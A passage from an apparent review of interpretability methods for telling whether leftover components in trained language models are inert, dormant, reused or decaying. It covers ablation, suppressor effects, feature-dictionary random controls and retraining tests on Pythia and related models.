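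The proportion of early-decaying features varies widely in other models. Pythia 160M also has many, while nearly all features in Pythia 6.9B persist. Most features in OLMo 2 7B emerge late, but its first available checkpoint is step 150. Based on their results for Pythia 1B without its earliest checkpoints, He and colleagues caution that OLMo 2 may lack early-decaying features because of the missing checkpoints, not because the model develops differently. The proportions also change with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

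He and colleagues suggest that the early-decaying features may record the first stage of language learning, when a model predicts words mainly by how common they are. If so, these features would be leftovers of a superseded mechanism in the strict sense.

They could also be remnants of the random starting weights. The learning rate rises over the first 1,430 steps and is about 2 per cent of its peak at step 32, so training has barely changed the matrix by then. A dictionary that has to reproduce the earliest checkpoints must therefore use some features to represent random weights. As training adds structure, the random part makes up a smaller share of each row, and the features that describe it weaken. A dictionary fitted from step 256 onward has less need for such features.

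A separate test in Pythia 160M fits this explanation. He and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the matrix. Its median accuracy was 49.9 per cent at the start, no better than chance. For 33 of the categories, the largest improvement came between steps 128 and 1,000, after most early-peaking features had peaked. The test didn't examine word frequency, so it doesn't rule out an early stage based on common words. Comparing the early-decaying features directly with the starting weights would be more decisive.

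The timing of the change is better supported than the label given to it. He and colleagues combined six measures of how the dictionary's features change, and in all three Pythia models the combined score was highest between about steps 512 and 1,600. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave this same window and the other gave the one next to it. Measures that don't use a dictionary also show the largest movement early in training, slightly before this window.

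This early change in the matrix affects how one should read the history of an attention head. The score of token v is h · w, where h is the final vector in the residual stream and w is the token's row. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Only the first term is due entirely to the layers before the unembedding matrix. In Pythia 1B at step 1,000, for instance, the vector after "The keys to the cabinet" gives "is" a higher score than "are", but "are" scores higher when He and colleagues combine the same vector with the final unembedding matrix.

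The matrix can lag well behind the rest of the model. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final vector whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. He et al. trained small models that differed only in how fast the matrix learned. When it learned more slowly, information already in the vectors took longer to appear in the model's output, but the final losses were nearly the same.

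An n-gram head could therefore seem to strengthen or fade during the first 1 per cent of Pythia's training even if its own weights did not change. For example, its contribution to the score of "Press" might fall between steps 512 and 1,600 because the unembedding row for "Press" moved away from the direction in which the head writes. Measuring the contribution at both checkpoints with the same unembedding matrix would remove that effect, though the rest of the residual stream may also have changed direction.

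## Can present tests tell the four states apart?

Changes in the unembedding matrix can make an attention head seem to fade when the head itself is steady. Ablation can also mislead, because other components may have been cancelling the removed component's output or performing the same function.

### A worked example of suppression

An invented network answers "yes" when a score is above zero and "no" when it is below. On familiar inputs, an old component adds 3 to the score, a suppressor subtracts 3 and the new mechanism adds 5. The old component and the suppressor cancel, so the total is 5. On one kind of unfamiliar input, the old component still adds 3, but the suppressor contributes nothing and the new mechanism subtracts 2, so the score is 3 − 2 = 1.

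The suppressor could be fixed or tracking. A fixed suppressor subtracts 3 on every familiar input, whatever the old component does. A tracking suppressor takes the old component's output as input and outputs its negative, so it outputs nothing when the old component is gone.

| Removed | Score on familiar inputs, fixed suppressor | Score on familiar inputs, tracking suppressor | Score on the unfamiliar input |
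|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Old component | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| Suppressor | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | −2 |

The old component is dormant in both networks, because it and its suppressor have no net effect on familiar inputs, but on the unfamiliar input it turns a "no" into a "yes". With the fixed suppressor, however, removing only the old component cuts the score from 5 to 2, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that the new mechanism uses the component and call it reused. With the tracking suppressor, the same removal changes nothing, so the component looks inert.

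The result also depends on the kind of ablation. If the old component writes 3 on every familiar input, its average output is 3. Replacing its output with that average changes nothing, even on the unfamiliar input where the component determines the answer. The effect on that input appears only when the output is set to zero.

### Suppressors in language models

Tracking suppressors exist in real models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). Over this range, the contribution E of a later component followed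 roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main neurons in the intact model, and this opposition shrinks in proportion to their signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition was present before the ablation, which only reduced it. Earlier researchers had called such changes self-repair, as if a backup had switched on after the ablation.

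They also point out that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. Zero is below neutral, like 4, but five times as far from it, so zeroing the neuron would strengthen the signal for "true".

The study covers one task, and the researchers chose the later components because their weights clearly related to words for truth and falsity. Suppressors could be much rarer elsewhere.

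A task in which the model must choose between two names shows how large the effect can be. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that removing the heads that suppress the right name raised its lead by 2.27, whereas removing the main heads that promote it lowered the lead by only about 0.30. Removing the suppressing heads also had a different effect once the researchers had weakened the main ones. For two components, an interaction term captures this kind of dependence:

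I = change(both removed) − change(old removed) − change(suppressor removed)

In the invented network, I on familiar inputs is 0 − (−3) − 3 = 0 with the fixed suppressor and 0 − 0 − 3 = −3 with the tracking one. Removing each component alone and then both together therefore tells the two networks apart.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some function-vector heads write the answer and others cancel it, and that the same heads can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another. An ablation on a single task could therefore make a head look like a harmful remnant even if it is useful in another task.

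### Ablation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In principle, ablating components on familiar inputs separates reused components from inert and dormant ones, and ablating the remaining components on unfamiliar inputs then separates dormant from inert. Li and colleagues had difficulty with both steps in their bracket-classifying networks.

Some of their two- and three-layer networks had attention heads that tracked nesting. A string breaks the nesting rule if, reading from the left, closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, as they do at the first symbol of ")(". Violation-detecting heads attended to positions where this happened. Sign-matching heads attended to those positions only when the string's last position was also a violation, and otherwise attended to the positions that obeyed the rule. Networks with either type of head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar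 strings, so one would expect both types to help apply it.

As a check, every head in a network was forced to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often on unfamiliar strings, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The sign-matching heads had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Ablating heads one at a time and replacing attention with its average both gave the same pattern.

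Sign-matching heads work against the network's rule, as a leftover might, but nobody has shown that they ever carried out an earlier rule. This is a more direct objection to calling them leftovers than the one Li and colleagues give, which is that weight decay made the heads more common. Their argument depends on weight decay removing leftovers, which it does not always do. They suspect that the heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

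On familiar strings, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average. Across networks, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. The correlation may be weak partly because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, a null result on familiar inputs is poor evidence that a component is inert. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

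Unfamiliar inputs can also change what a head does. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones, so a role measured on one set of inputs may not apply to the other.

### Ablation late in training

The same intervention can have opposite effects at different checkpoints. In Pythia 160M, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal vectors at the second mention of the repeated name with random numbers. This raised the right name's lead over the repeated one by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The information at that position was therefore harmful at step 2,000 and had become essential by the end. Because the intervention erases everything stored there, it can't show whether any particular component changed its role.

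Redundancy makes the states even harder to tell apart in late checkpoints. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, removed single attention heads from Pythia models and measured how well the models could still copy. In the smallest model, soon after copying appeared, exactly two heads were individually necessary, a previous-token head and an induction head. In the final checkpoints of the 410-million and one-billion-parameter models, no single head was necessary, since accuracy stayed at 0.95 whichever one Dong removed. Destroying copying took the removal of at least one or two heads in small or early models and at least three in large, late ones.

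Dong concludes that copying had spread across interchangeable components, and advises researchers to dissect a circuit soon after an ability appears. Early dissection does give clearer results. Between steps 1,000 and 16,000, across several model sizes and abilities, removing one necessary head left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. The drop is large partly because the analysis counts a head as necessary only if removing it does serious damage.

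This advice only partly solves the problem for leftovers. Early dissection can show what a component used to do, but its present state has to be tested at a later checkpoint, where removing single components is least informative. Researchers need to remove groups of components at that checkpoint. They also need to consider suppressors, because a suppressor that weakens when a head is removed can hide the loss of that head, just as a copy can.

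Redundancy doesn't always grow, however. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that removing two heads from the finished OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy on an induction test from 1.00 to 0.05 per cent, while removing random pairs from the same layers did not have this effect. The model's induction ability was weak to begin with, but it evidently depended almost entirely on those two heads. In Pythia 1B, accuracy kept falling as the researchers also removed heads with weaker induction patterns.

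Subject–verb agreement in Pythia shows the opposite trend. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), fewer neurons carried the computation as training went on, and the three most important attention heads changed in every run. In one run, the computation spread over more neurons again without any loss of agreement behaviour. Stable behaviour therefore does not guarantee that the same parts are producing it.

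The last stage of training can also change the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and located the 30 per cent of components that mattered most for the two-name task. That circuit scored 50 to 70 per cent on the paper's measure of necessity from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, but 9 to 13 per cent after a short final stage on curated text. On another task, removing random components did as much damage as removing an equally large circuit of top-ranked ones, so without a random control, researchers can mistake general damage from an ablation for evidence of a specific role.

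### Searches for a second mechanism

If a network contains a backup mechanism, researchers should be able to find it by removing the main one and repeating their search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause.

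The researchers ran a model on the "flooded" prompt but gave selected connections the values they had on the "inspected" prompt. They then measured how much of the preference for a person this restored:

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded)

Here m is the model's average preference for words for people over words for inanimate things. A faithfulness of 1 means the selected connections restore the whole difference, and 0 means they restore none of it.

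Circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 used 1.7 per cent of the connections in Qwen and roughly 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. Punzo and colleagues removed each circuit and searched again, and the highest faithfulness they found in any model was about 0.0004. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the highest values were between 0.016 and 0.056.

This is good evidence against a strong, compact backup for this task. Punzo and colleagues note that their search could miss a backup that is diffuse or that needs other inputs or another objective. Removing one of the most important connections, which runs from the input to the first-layer neurons, could also deprive a backup of information it needs.

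Such a search might miss a dormant leftover for a more basic reason. It targets a second way to produce the present behaviour, but a dormant mechanism would produce the old behaviour. In the bracket task, a search for another circuit that counts brackets wouldn't find one that judges by the first symbol. To find the old circuit, the search would have to use strings for which the two rules give different answers, and score the results by the old rule.

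Finding another circuit would not tell the states apart either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches on different inputs can return circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. A newly found circuit might therefore be another sample of the present mechanism rather than a remnant of an earlier one.

### Random controls for feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary can show whether a direction persists across checkpoints and whether it is weakening. This helps separate decaying leftovers from steady ones, but inert, dormant and reused features can all look the same until someone removes them. Researchers can also easily mistake a readable feature for one that training produced.

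Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and then tested whether the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the internal vectors of both kinds of network about equally well.

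Much of the structure that raises scores on these measures probably comes from the text. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random vector for each token, even when a word was repeated. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

One difference was that features from the random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks fired on a wider range in the later layers. A long-lived feature that fires only on "the" could therefore reflect the input and the starting weights rather than an early mechanism. Pythia's step 0 checkpoint, saved before training began, is the obvious comparison.

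The dictionary's own training also needs a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the parameters stayed at or near their random starting values. The fully trained ones explained significantly more of the variation in the models' internal vectors in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on a causal editing test in only 20. Each comparison used three seeds, so the study may have missed some real differences.

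### Further training as a test

Researchers can restart training from a saved checkpoint to see whether a component is still shrinking. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) applied this approach to whole networks, using one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong sorted their checkpoints into bins by weight norm and training loss. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong continued training both with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and without the change, then compared test losses after 500 steps. Three repetitions showed how much of the response was due to chance.

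The measure of reproducibility was

ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repetitions)

ρ was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094), or 0.93, so checkpoints in the same bin differed consistently in how they responded. Test loss typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints, compared with 1.25 between repetitions. After 2,000 steps, ρ had fallen to 0.53 because chance differences had grown.

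The bins were coarse, and checkpoints in the same bin could still differ considerably in training loss, which may account for some of the variation in response. The result therefore does not quite show that networks alike in every measured respect can respond differently to further training.

Truong also computed 15 further measures of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, they helped to predict the response. Across runs, adding them to weight norm and loss seemed to match checkpoints with similar responses 16.1 per cent better, but shuffled measures did at least as well in 30 per cent of control trials. The measures failed to identify equivalent networks, which is a weaker result than finding checkpoints with identical measurements but different responses. All the checkpoints came from before the networks first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, so the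 results provide little evidence about leftovers after grokking.

The same method could be useful for a single component. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, tripling weight decay for 200 steps would shrink a weight with no gradient to 55 per cent of its size, compared with 82 per cent under normal decay. If the component shrank less than this, or recovered afterwards, the gradient would be supporting it. In Pythia 1B, the same treatment at the peak learning rate would make a difference of only about 0.1 per cent, so researchers would need to increase weight decay far more. The test would not distinguish an inert component from a fully silenced dormant one, because both could lack a gradient.

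### A sequence of tests for one component

No single test separates all four states, but a sequence could:

1. **Establish the component's history.** Ablate it at early checkpoints on training data and compare the damage with that from random components in the same layer. If it never helped to determine the outputs, it isn't a leftover. The search should include every component that mattered early, as Xu's did for induction heads, and not only those in the finished circuit.
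2. **Follow the same weights.** Track their size and their effect on the output, and compare any decline with the rate that weight decay alone would produce. If the decline continues when training resumes, the component is decaying. An attention pattern is not enough, because a head can lose its induction pattern and still help with induction.
3. **Remove it in combinations on familiar inputs.** Ablate the component alone, with possible copies and with possible suppressors, using both zero and average outputs. Then repeat the test with later components held at their normal values, which exposes a tracking suppressor. If the new mechanism suffers even when the suppressors are gone too, the component is probably reused.
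4. **Test inputs on which the old and new mechanisms disagree.** If the old behaviour returns and removing the component abolishes it, the component is dormant. If nothing changes on a wide range of inputs, it is provisionally inert.
5. **Check whether apparent reuse depends on history.** Swap the component's weights between checkpoints, and suppress the old mechanism throughout a new run. If the later mechanism develops in the same way regardless, it may share the component without having inherited it.

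Several of the best-known cases lack at least one of these steps.

| Possible leftover | Study | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth frequency in the addition network | Nanda and colleagues | showing that it ever helped to determine the outputs |
| Selective neurons in ResNet-50 | Ranadive and colleagues | following individual neurons through training |
| First-symbol circuit in bracket networks | Li and colleagues | locating the circuit early and following its weights |
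| Induction heads that become function-vector heads | Yin and Steinhardt | ablating them before the end of training |
| Readable long-lived features in Pythia 160M | Stecher and colleagues | ablating them separately at earlier checkpoints |
| Second layer of the Omniglot network | Singh and colleagues | testing the final second layer from the run without in-context learning |
| Three lost induction heads in Pythia 1B | Xu | ablating them on ordinary text and in combination with possible suppressors |

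The lost heads in Pythia 1B are probably the easiest case to finish. Ablations have shown that these heads once mattered for induction, the checkpoints are public, and the remaining tests require no new training run.
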